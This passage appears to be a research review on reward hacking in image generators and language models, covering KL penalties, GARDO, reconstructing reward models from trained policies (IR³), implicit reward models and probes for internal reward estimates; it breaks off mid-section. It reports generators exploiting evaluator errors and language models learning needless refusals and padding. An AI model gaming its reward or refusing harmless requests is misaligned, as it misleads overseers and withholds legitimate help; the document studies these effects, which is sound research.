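A KL penalty is the usual protection against reward hacking, but it slows down good changes as well as bad ones. In theory, if two pictures are equally likely under the reference model and one scores higher by an amount d, a fully trained generator with a penalty of strength β produces the higher-scoring one e^(d/β) times as often. With d = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that is about 20 times, whether or not the higher score is deserved. In practice, Liang and colleagues found that runs with the penalty took longer to reach a given score, but their pictures at that score had similar faults to those from runs without it.

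GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the penalty selectively. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training score, then subtracts the average share it beats under two other reward models. If the training score measures legible text, a picture that beats 95% of the batch on that score but only 30% and 40% under the other two models gets 0.60, which is suspiciously high. GARDO penalizes only about a tenth of the pictures, those with the largest differences. It also replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the generator, and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

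After the same 600 steps, GARDO scored 0.92 on legible text and plain Flow-GRPO scored 0.93. But GARDO scored higher on HPSv3 (9.75 versus 8.11) and on diversity (21.6 versus 18.2). Two of the reward models that He and colleagues use to report success also flag suspicious pictures, so improvements on those two are weaker evidence. HPSv3 was not used for flagging. Two generators can therefore get nearly the same score from an evaluator while differing greatly in how much they exploit its errors.

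### Whether the gradient makes hacking worse

Hong and colleagues mention a 2024 hypothesis by Yinan Zhang, Eric Tzeng and others that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than score-only methods because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. A good argument for this is that the gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, including changes to individual pixels that nobody would notice or want. A score-only learner has to produce a flawed picture by chance before training can reinforce it.

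A fair test has to stop both methods at the same score, because gradient training raises the score much faster. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to raise the aesthetic score to 7.4, far more than the gradient method, DRaFT. After equal amounts of training, a generator tuned with the gradient will have a much higher score, so its pictures might look worse even if both methods do the same damage per point gained.

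Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, made such a comparison, but only among methods that use the evaluator's score without its gradient. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including DDPO, until its aesthetic score had risen from 5.5 to about 6.0. Across the methods, one diversity measure then ranged from 0.52 to 0.65, against 0.65 for the untuned generator, and the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) ranged from 49 to 101. Because score-only methods vary this much, comparing one of them with one gradient method would be weak evidence about gradients in general.

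The choice of denoising steps also matters. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) restricted DDPO's updates to the middle of the process, on average from about step 5 to step 32. At an aesthetic score of 7, diversity was 0.67, compared with 0.58 when DDPO updated every step, and two other preference models also gave higher scores. They attribute this to the image being too chaotic early on for the final score to be informative, and to late updates mostly overfitting fine details. One-step DRaFT takes its gradient from the final step, so it differs from ordinary DDPO in both the kind of feedback and the steps the feedback comes through. To isolate the effect of the gradient, an experiment would have to keep the evaluator, denoising steps, penalty and final score the same.

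In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one reward model in two ways, following its gradient with ReFL and using only its scores with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. The reward model is built from a diffusion model and scores latents instead of pixels, which cut the peak memory of a ReFL step by about half. Over 150 steps of ReFL, its score rose together with that of PickScore, a preference model kept out of training, and they saw no obvious hacking early on. In the much longer Flow-GRPO run, PickScore stopped rising or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people who weren't in the prompts and drifting towards an anime style. The runs differ too much in length to rank the two methods, but the hacking they describe occurred in the run without the gradient.

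A learner can hack a reward model without its gradient. When He and colleagues trained on scores alone, noise still appeared, which one might expect only a gradient to find. A long enough search by trial and error can reach the evaluator's errors. Gradient feedback may still do more damage for each point of score gained, but these experiments don't measure that.

### What the tuned generator has learned

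The effects of training carry over to new prompts. He and colleagues measured legible text on prompts outside the training set, and Clark and colleagues trained a generator on 45 animal names and saw the effects extend to other subjects. The generator must have learned something more general than a set of high-scoring pictures.

Clark and colleagues left the generator's original weights W alone and trained a small correction, C, so that the tuned generator used W + C. Using W + sC, with s between 0 and 1, produces pictures between the original style and the rewarded one. Adding together corrections from two reward models mixes their styles. These results would be surprising if each correction encoded in detail how its reward model judges every picture, but they are what one would expect if most of the correction were a general shift in style.

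The shift depends on the evaluator. Clark and colleagues got quite different pictures from the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore, even with the same starting generator and random noise. Scores from other reward models also show that tuned generators haven't simply learned to make better pictures. *Explore or Converge?* compared seven methods, all of which raised the aesthetic score and lowered HPSv2. PickScore fell with four and rose with three. Hong and colleagues found no consistent rise in PickScore when they trained on HPS, although both reward models come from fine-tuning the same kind of network on people's choices between pictures. But training the larger Janus-Pro on the object detector also raised its ORM score, since both evaluators concentrate on objects.

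These results pass the dependence test easily, but they are only moderate evidence that the generators learned about one particular evaluator, because an object detector and an aesthetic score are supposed to measure different things. A sharper test would use two reward models trained on the same human choices from different random starting weights, like the sibling classifiers that Baluja and Fischer attacked. If a generator tuned on one scored just as well with the other, it would have learned what the two have in common. Any gap between the two scores would reflect something specific to its own evaluator.

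An outsider can infer some of the evaluator's preferences from the pictures. The unrequested people in Liu and colleagues' experiment reflect their reward model's tendency to score pictures of people higher. But a few preferences aren't enough to reconstruct the scores, and an outsider could easily infer from the extra limbs a preference that the evaluator doesn't have.

It is harder to establish that a tuned generator uses a model of its evaluator internally. Its internal activity might predict the reward model's score, but an untuned generator's activity can support similar predictions. Liu and colleagues froze a pretrained diffusion model's weights and trained only a small network to read its internal activity. The network's predictions agreed with people's choices 70.3% of the time across four test sets, compared with 71.5% when they also adapted the diffusion model and 74.8% for HPSv3.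 The frozen diffusion model had never received a reward, so finding the same information in a tuned generator would by itself be weak evidence that the generator had learned it from the reward model.

### A critic built from the generator

Liang and colleagues used this latent knowledge to train a critic. They made it by copying a pretrained generator and adding a few layers that output a single number. The critic takes a half-denoised picture z_t, the step t and the prompt, and predicts the average score the evaluator will give the finished picture. Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction and the actual score.

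The critic gives each denoising step its own feedback. Suppose a half-finished picture is equally likely to end with a score of 0.4 or 0.8, so a good critic predicts 0.6. If the next step raises the prediction to 0.7, that step gets credit for 0.1, even if later steps make the picture worse. DDPO would give every step the same credit.

The critic is an explicit model of the evaluator, but its range is limited because it learns from pictures that the current generator makes, and its predictions depend on how that generator would finish them. The evaluator was a worse starting point for the critic than the generator was. When Liang and colleagues built the critic from the HPS reward model, which supplied the scores, training reached 0.350 on that reward model, compared with 0.391 when they built it from the generator. Half-denoised pictures look unlike anything the reward model learned to grade,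 but a diffusion model handles them at every step.

The generator can also learn without such a model. Flow-GRPO's method has no critic. It uses the group average in place of a critic's prediction, and it reached 0.378 in the same setting. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the gap was even smaller, 0.360 against 0.364.

Liang and colleagues also tried keeping the critic after training. At each denoising step, they calculated the gradient of the critic's predicted score with respect to the latent and nudged the latent towards a higher score. This works even for an evaluator such as GenEval that has no usable gradient, since the critic supplies one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one picture steered this way scored higher on HPS than the best of several unsteered ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored higher than a single unsteered picture but lower than the best of several. A system that keeps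 its critic as a whole passes the internal use test, because an estimate of the score shapes every picture it makes. But the estimate comes from a separate network, which developers can remove without changing the generator's weights.

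## Reconstructing a reward model from a language model's answers

An outsider can guess a few of an evaluator's preferences from the pictures a tuned image generator produces, but can in theory learn much more from a language model trained with a KL penalty. If training reaches its exact optimum, anyone who can read the probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model can calculate the reward model's score for every answer, apart from one unknown constant per prompt. Researchers have used this result to reconstruct reward models from real language models, and the reconstructions match the originals well. It is less clear how much of the match is due to the particular reward model used in training.

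### The best policy under a drift penalty

Take a single prompt. Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, r(y) for the answer's score, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy p that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β E[log(p(y) / p_ref(y))],

where both averages run over answers drawn from p. The second average, the KL divergence, measures the policy's drift from the reference model.

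A candidate for the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by the sum Z of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1:

q(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(q(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z.

If we substitute this for r(y) in the training objective, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β E[log(p(y) / q(y))].

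The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining average is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. So q is the best policy. One special case is the rule for image generators that the better of two equally likely pictures appears e^(d/β) times as often.

### Reading the scores back

The rearranged formula already contains the inversion. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, multiplied by β, equals the reward minus β log Z, and Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Suppose there are three possible answers and β = 1:

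| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The products add up to Z = 3.137, whose logarithm is 1.143. Adding 1.143 to each log-ratio gives the rewards of 1, 0 and 2. An outsider who doesn't know Z can't do this addition, but can still find the differences between the rewards, because they equal the differences between the log-ratios.

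The outsider would misjudge the reward from the trained model alone. That model gives C only slightly more probability than A, so the logarithms of their probabilities differ by 0.08 instead of 1. Answer A also becomes less likely during training, even though its score is above the average of 0.9, because some of its probability moves to C. The outsider has to compare the two models to recover the reward. In the canteen, one can infer little about the taster from a card that reads "eight grams of salt" without knowing that the old card read "five".

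An outsider who doesn't know β can recover the reward differences only up to a common factor, because halving both the rewards and β would produce the same trained model. The outsider can still recover the ranking of the answers to each prompt. This is far more than the peaked toy preserved, because its output converged on the best point and lost all other information about the score. The penalty prevents that collapse by keeping some probability on every answer the reference model might give.

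A weak penalty makes the scores much harder to recover from answers alone. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives answer A about once in 8,800 attempts and B about once in 320 million. The probabilities still determine the scores exactly, but someone who could only collect answers would see almost only C.

### Training that stops early

In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) build on the same formula and state its assumption that policy optimization works perfectly. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the log-ratios reflect both how often the learner tried each answer and how well that answer scored.

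In the three-answer example, one small policy-gradient step produces log-ratios that distort the reward gaps. Suppose the learner has one adjustable number per answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The advantages are 0.1 for A, −0.9 for B and 1.1 for C. On average, each number changes in proportion to the advantage times the probability of trying that answer, which gives 0.05, −0.27 and 0.22. The log-ratios therefore put A ahead of B by 0.32 units and C ahead of A by 0.17, although the true gaps are equal. If C had started at 0.05 and B at 0.45, even the ranking would be wrong, because A would rise by 0.20 and C by only 0.07.

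The assumption that training reaches the exact optimum matters most for answers the learner never tries. At that optimum, the log-ratio would be correct even for the multilingual gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found to outscore GPT-5's answers. A trained chatbot's probabilities would then contain a complete record of its evaluator's errors, including errors on text it would never write. In practice, a chatbot is scored on gibberish only if it writes some during training, so the probability it gives such text mostly reflects side effects of training on other answers.

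### Many rewards for one policy

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the training of language models in these terms. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is called the *identifiability problem*. In the simplest setting, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. The drift penalty rules this out, since a reward of zero would have left the trained model identical to the reference model.

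Some ambiguity remains even at the exact optimum. An evaluator that gave every answer to one prompt five extra points would train the same policy, so we can't tell from the recovered scores whether the evaluator rated a good poem above a good proof. The credit for individual words is also undetermined. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) splits a trained model's log-probability for each token into a task reward and the change in a quantity called a potential. Over a whole answer, the intermediate potentials cancel, so a reward of 6 at the end of a three-word answer has the same effect as a reward of 2 after each word.

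These ambiguities would hardly matter if the goal were only to rank answers to the same prompt. But with limited data and imperfect training, quite different rewards may fit the observed answers about equally well. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) criticizes earlier work on language models for leaving this problem unresolved, and keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues try to narrow the possibilities by concentrating on pairs of answers that the current reconstruction ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

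### Learning a reward from paired answers

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward without using the probabilities of either the trained model or the reference model. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the trained model and four from the reference model. A separate network with 98 million weights gives each answer a number R and is trained to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that it picks a given answer is exp(R) for that answer divided by the sum of exp(R) over all five.

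The three-answer example shows why the numbers approximate the reward. Suppose each model wrote one answer, and the two answers are A and C. The probability that the trained model wrote C and the reference model wrote A is 0.471 × 0.5, or 0.236. The probability of the reverse is 0.433 × 0.2, or 0.087. The odds are 2.72 to 1, which is e¹, and C's reward is 1 higher than A's. The network therefore gets the odds right when its numbers for two answers differ by the difference in their rewards, divided by β if β isn't 1. Z and the reference probabilities cancel, so the network doesn't have to calculate them.

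To test the method, Beigi and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-2-7B and trained it against five known reward models. They then compared each reconstruction with the reward model that had done the training:

| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pairs ranked alike | Overlap of top tenths | Win rate of retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
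| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The Spearman correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the answers, with 1 for identical rankings. The percentage of pairs ranked alike adds little information, since two bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.9 would agree on about 86% of pairs. The overlap between the top tenths is more surprising, because one would expect about 70% for such scores. The reconstructions may be especially accurate for high-scoring answers, or those answers may form a distinct group that is easy to recognize.

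For the last column, the researchers trained a new policy from the reference model on the reconstructed reward, with the same settings as the original run. GPT-4 then compared its answers with the original policy's, so 50% would mean no preference. The new policies lost slightly more often than they won in all five cases. In a related comparison, the reference model itself won 18.2%. The known reward model gave the reference model an average score of 2.15, the original policy 4.55, and the policy trained on the reconstructed reward 4.41. Training on the reconstruction therefore recovered about 94% of the original gain in score.

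But copying a policy's behaviour doesn't require recovering its reward. Beigi and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They used the original policy's answers as the better ones and the reference model's as the worse. The resulting policy won 49.6% of comparisons, while one trained only to imitate the original's answers won 38.5%.

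More data and a larger network improved the reconstruction only up to a point. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed there with 100,000. Doubling the network to 210 million weights made no difference either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the limit is how much information the differences between the two models' answers contain.

### How well reward models agree anyway

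A correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the right reward model means little unless we also know how strongly the same reconstruction correlates with wrong ones. IR³ does not include this check, but other studies suggest what it might show.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from explicit criteria. They turned the published constitution for the chatbot Claude into a list of separately graded behaviours, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act, and used 89 of them. A language model graded answers on each behaviour and also ranked whole answers by the constitution. The researchers weighted the behaviour grades to best predict these rankings, then compared the resulting reward with five neural reward models they had not used to build it.

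On answers to potentially harmful requests, the two kinds of reward agreed about as closely as the neural reward models agreed with one another. This held when the graders were the language models Gemma and Qwen. A version restricted to positive weights for good behaviours and negative weights for bad ones had Spearman correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with the five neural reward models, although nobody had fitted it to any of them. IR³'s results fall inside that range.

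A reconstruction could match the best result in IR³ while containing nothing specific to the reward model used in training. Suppose each reward model's score is the sum of a part shared by all reward models and an independent part, and any two reward models correlate at 0.8. A reconstruction that captured only the shared part would correlate with each of them at √0.8, or 0.89.

Gaebler and colleagues found agreement partly because their test offered a refusal, a harmful answer and milder versions of that answer for each request, which should be easy for most reward models to rank. When GPT-OSS did the grading, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.50, and agreement was also lower on political questions, feedback on users' writing and job recommendations. If two reward models correlate at 0.45, the same calculation gives 0.67 for a reconstruction of only what they share, so a result of 0.89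 would be good evidence that the reconstruction also captured something specific to one of them.

Other comparisons found considerable disagreement:

- Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies. All the rankings correlated positively, but to very different degrees. Of two reward models from the same developer, one put "love" and "wonder" near the top and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last.
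- *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs, with the same frozen language model underneath. Their scores for the same answers still varied substantially, and by more than a constant offset.
- *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had reward models choose the best of 16 answers. Two reward models built on different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

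*Helping or Herding?* also found that reward models disagreed more as training went on, because each policy became closely tuned to the reward model that trained it. A reconstruction could therefore recover features specific to that reward model. But this doesn't show that IR³ recovered them, since even a policy trained on one of the other four reward models might have won nearly half of GPT-4's comparisons.

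Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit quirks from the language model they start from, so a reconstruction could also match its target by accident if both started from the same model. Beigi and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the reconstruction from three different language models. The correlation was 0.88 or 0.89 each time, so a shared starting point probably doesn't explain much of the match.

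A fairly easy experiment could settle most of this by calculating all 25 correlations between five reward models and their reconstructions. If each reconstruction had a correlation of about 0.87 with its own reward model and 0.5 with the others, the trained policies would clearly contain information about their particular evaluators. If the correlations with the other reward models were around 0.8, the method would mostly be recovering a general idea of a good answer.

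Beigi and colleagues have some evidence about evaluators' errors. They split the reconstructed reward into many small features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of examples labelled as reward hacking. In a case of length bias, they found 22 such features, related to verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. In a case of excessive caution, they found 19, related to refusals, hedging and stock safety phrases. Penalizing such features in further training cut the refusal rate for harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

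Padding and needless refusals aren't part of what makes an answer good, so these features are more informative than the overall correlation. But the researchers selected the features using examples of these faults, so it isn't surprising that the features describe them. The method also attributes any difference between the trained model's answers and the reference model's to the reward, so it would wrongly count side effects of training, like the image generators' extra limbs, as preferences of the evaluator.

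### A policy used as a reward model

If a trained model's log-ratio approximates a reward, one could skip the reconstruction and use the log-ratio to score answers directly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an *implicit reward model*. They compared it with an *explicit* one, which multiplies the language model's internal representation of the whole answer by a list of weights to get a score. Both kinds learned from the same preference pairs with the same loss, and started from the same language models. The table gives the share of new pairs that each ranked correctly after training on general chat:

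| New answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones on ordinary chat and on rewordings, but better on unfamiliar subjects. In a more controlled experiment, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. After training, both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

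Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how one training step changes the scores of other answers. For an explicit model, the change depends on how similar the answers' internal representations are, and these tend to reflect meaning. For an implicit model, it also depends on the exact tokens. Probabilities add up to 1, so if training makes "Certainly" a more likely opening for an answer, other openings become less likely. "Definitely" may lose a lot of probability because it was also a likely opening. Rewarding one wording can therefore lower the score of another with the same meaning.

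They prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers when the internal representations stay fixed. Each training pair then changes the output weights only for its own two tokens. The difference in score between two tokens that never appeared in training therefore doesn't change, so the implicit model ranks them no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations already separate good answers from bad.

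Razin and colleagues reject another explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained language models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models classified 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but never produced a correct route. Training had raised the probability of correct routes relative to incorrect ones, but correct routes remained too unlikely to appear. A language model's probabilities can therefore contain a good evaluator that does not show in its answers.

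In mathematics, the log-ratio can be a useful reward. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained implicit reward models on about 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions marked only right or wrong. A log-ratio is a sum of one term per token, so it also scores each step of a solution. These scores were better for picking out correct solutions than those of a rival method that labels each step by sampling many continuations, and they took a small fraction of the computation. When the implicit model started from a language model that had already been trained on preferences, leaving out the reference probabilities hardly reduced accuracy. The trained model's probabilities can therefore be enough to choose among solutions, even though they don't determine the reward.

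The implicit models in both studies learned from labelled answers, without a separate reward model, so the results may not fully apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The results are still a reason for caution about IR³, which fits an explicit reward model to a policy's answers. That reward model can use its internal representations to score wordings that the policy would treat quite differently. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from its own network and pretrained features instead of from the policy.

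### Recovery without use

Even a perfect, specific reconstruction would only show that an outsider can work out the evaluator's scores. IR³ stores its estimate of the reward in the outsider's network. The trained language model doesn't contain the reference model's original weights, and it can run without comparing its probabilities with the reference model's.

The theory implies that an ideal learner takes account of an answer's likely score while still writing it. Yuan and colleagues show that the log-ratio of an unfinished answer tracks a forecast of the final score, averaged in a particular way over the reference model's possible continuations. Suppose that in the three-answer example, A and B begin with "yes" and C begins with "no". The forecast is 1.14 before the first word, 0.73 after "yes" and 2 after "no". The reference model begins with "yes" 80% of the time. The ideal learner does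 so with probability 0.8 × e^(0.73 − 1.14), or 53%, because "yes" lowers the forecast.

This comes close to the internal use test, but a learner can output 53% without ever calculating the forecast, as a table that stored the number would. The 53% is the product of a habit inherited from the reference model (0.8) and a factor due to the reward (0.66), but many other pairs of factors would give the same product. A real network might keep the two factors separate, with some of its activity tracking the expected score. Training might instead have merged them into a single new habit, and the network's answers would be the same either way.

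## Looking for the reward signal inside a trained language model

A language model's answers can't show whether it computes an estimate of its evaluator's score, so some researchers have looked at its activations. The first direct attempt, in 2023, found a faint signal at best. Later studies found clearer signals, but much of what they found seems to predate the reward training.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

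A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train on a network's activations. If h is the list of activations at some word, a linear probe computes w·h + b, and training adjusts w and b until this output matches a label, such as a rating of the word. If the probe also predicts well on new words, the activations contain information about the rating. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can *ablate* a pattern by setting it to zero, or *steer* the network by adding to the pattern.

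Activations usually mix many concepts, which makes it hard to tell what a probe has detected. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of patterns, called features, with a penalty for using many at once. For example, it might split the activations (3, 1) into twice a feature (1, 0) that responds to film titles plus a feature (1, 1) that responds to praise. Features are often easier to describe than raw activations, but the language model may not use them in its own computation.

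### A word list in place of a reward model

Marks and colleagues chose an evaluator whose scores they knew in full, VADER, which is a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). A language model continued the opening of a film review, and its reward was the sum of the words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and 10. If the only rated words were "brilliant" (2.8), "funny" (1.9) and "boring" (−1.3), the reward would be 0.68. The learners were three small language models with 70 to 160 million weights, trained with a KL penalty.

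After the reward training, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most. They then made labels for a probe from sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The label for "great" was the distance between its features and those of "okay", and the label for "awful" was the negative of its distance from "okay". The researchers rescaled these labels to the range of the reward, trained the probe to predict them, and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

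The method assumes that the more strongly the evaluator rates a word, the further the word moves the activations from neutral. But "great" and "okay" also differ in meaning and in how common they are, and these differences affect the distance too. Distances are never negative, so the researchers supplied the signs themselves, using their own knowledge of which words were positive.

### Mostly the right sign, nearly random order

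| Model | Rank correlation | p-value | Correct sign, positive words | Correct sign, negative words | Reward before ablation | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82% | 91% | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81% | 92% | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76% | 84% | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that the probe and the word list put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The value of 0.093, the only one of the three that is statistically significant, means that they agreed on about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The GPT-Neo probe, for instance, scored "yes" above "masterpiece" (1.9 and 1.3), although their ratings were 1.7 and 3.1. Among negative words alone, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

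The signs look much better, but the researchers had put the correct signs into the training labels, so the result mainly shows that the activations separate positive words from negative ones. It is also hard to reconcile with the low correlations. With Pythia-160m's percentages, if we pair every positive word with every negative one, both words have the correct sign in 75% of pairs. If these mixed pairs made up half of all pairs, and the order among words of the same sign were random, the correlation would be at least 0.25. Perhaps most of the words in the correlation test had the same sign. Marks and colleagues say that the probe's training data were highly imbalanced.

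They also tuned the same three models and a larger one, Gemma-2b, with DPO, and trained probes on the simpler task of telling only whether the implied feedback was good or bad. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate. This is suspiciously high for the models tuned to be helpful assistants, since explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiments ranked only 75% of new chat answers correctly. The probes probably relied on something easier to detect than people's preferences, such as a difference introduced by how the researchers made the labels.

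For the ablation, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the features and picked out those related to the sentiment task. Setting these to zero lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and made no difference in GPT-Neo. So some of these features seem to help Pythia-160m produce rewarded words. But Marks and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the same number of unrelated features. And a feature for praise would help any language model write praise, even one that was never rewarded for it.

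The probe's predictions for Pythia-160m were more accurate for words that the tuned model generated more often. A learner that knew only how its evaluator rated the words it generated would show this pattern, because with score-only feedback a word's rating can affect the reward only if the word appears in an output. But common words also appear more often in pretraining text, so the model may represent them better. To separate the two explanations, one could compare words that were equally common before reward training but that the tuned model uses at very different rates.

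### The missing control

Language models already learn word sentiment in pretraining, so these results need to be compared with results from the same kind of probe on the untuned model. Marks and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their baseline was a probe with random weights, which had a correlation of −0.037. This shows how an untrained probe scores, but not how well a trained probe would do on a model that had never received a reward.

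In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small, a language model without reward training. A single direction in its activations separated positive from negative words with 78% to 89% accuracy, depending on how they found the direction. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. These figures cover only words at the extremes of the direction, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 76% to 92% in the reward study, but sentiment representations that existed before reward training could plausibly account for all of that result.

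The direction also affects what untuned models do. In the larger Pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the component along this direction between positive and negative phrases from film reviews, which reversed the model's sentiment classification in 53.5% of cases. Removing sentiment features should therefore make a model write less positively even if it never had reward training.

An early version of the Marks study did compare tuned models with untuned ones, though without probes. GPT-4 described features from both, and the researchers added up the VADER ratings of the words in the descriptions, ignoring the signs. The totals were 38% to 57% higher for the tuned models. This is the right comparison, but the descriptions are an unreliable measure. In untuned Pythia-70m, GPT-4 described 13 of 50 features as concerning sentiment about films. Marks and colleagues thought this highly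 improbable, and suspected that the descriptions were skewed because all the sample texts were film reviews. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, and in many settings automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for properly trained models.

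Comparing a model before and after training can work well without such descriptions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures how training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that difference to the activations makes the model write text similar to its training data, which reveals the subject of the training. But the subject gives much less information than the evaluator's scores would. If one model were rewarded for praising films and another for panning them, this method might show only that both were trained on film reviews.

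### Estimates of success in reasoning models

Many language models now learn from a program that checks whether their final answers are correct. A model could do well by making the same check itself. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this in an arithmetic game, where it has to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. After reward training, the model tried combinations one by one and marked each as a success or a failure.

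Just before the model wrote this mark, a linear probe distinguished successes from failures with over 90% accuracy at most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model label a wrong attempt correct. Lee and colleagues also found 33 attention heads (components that copy information between positions in the text) that attended back to the target number. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from identifying correct solutions.

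This passes the internal use test, because the model computes whether an attempt is correct and its output depends on the result. But it fails the specificity check, since anyone who can do arithmetic can work out the checker's verdict. Lee and colleagues also found similar components in the language model before its reward training, so the training seems to have used an ability to check sums that the model already had.

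Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would eventually answer correctly. Less than 1% of the activations were enough for the prediction, and they call these "value neurons". In a mathematics model trained with rewards, setting the top 1% to zero in a single layer cut accuracy from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, but hardly changed recall of facts. Accuracy was 74.6% after removing random neurons and 76.4% after removing neurons chosen by a probe for the next token.

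The controls make it unlikely that removing an arbitrary 1% of neurons would do this much damage. But neurons can be essential to solving problems without encoding a forecast of success. Xu and colleagues note that the chosen neurons may include some with unusually large activations, whose removal could be disruptive for other reasons. The forecasts are also only modestly accurate. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, a value-neuron probe applied before the answer begins has a 67% chance of ranking a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong. Ranking by question length alone achieves 62%.

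A related probe, which uses the model's activations to estimate how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success, was more useful. Xu and colleagues had models generate four candidate paragraphs at a time and kept the one the probe rated highest. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Choosing by the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the original model's gave 63.5%, even though that ratio recovers the reward in theory.

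Xu and colleagues don't compare their probes with probes on the same model before reward training. They found that value neurons occupy similar positions in two models trained separately from the same original. We would expect this if the original model already had these neurons, though similar training could also have produced them in both.

### Rewards for arbitrary choices

Prior knowledge is less of a problem if the reward favors an arbitrary choice. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) trained 50 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The training used DPO, so there was no separate evaluator.

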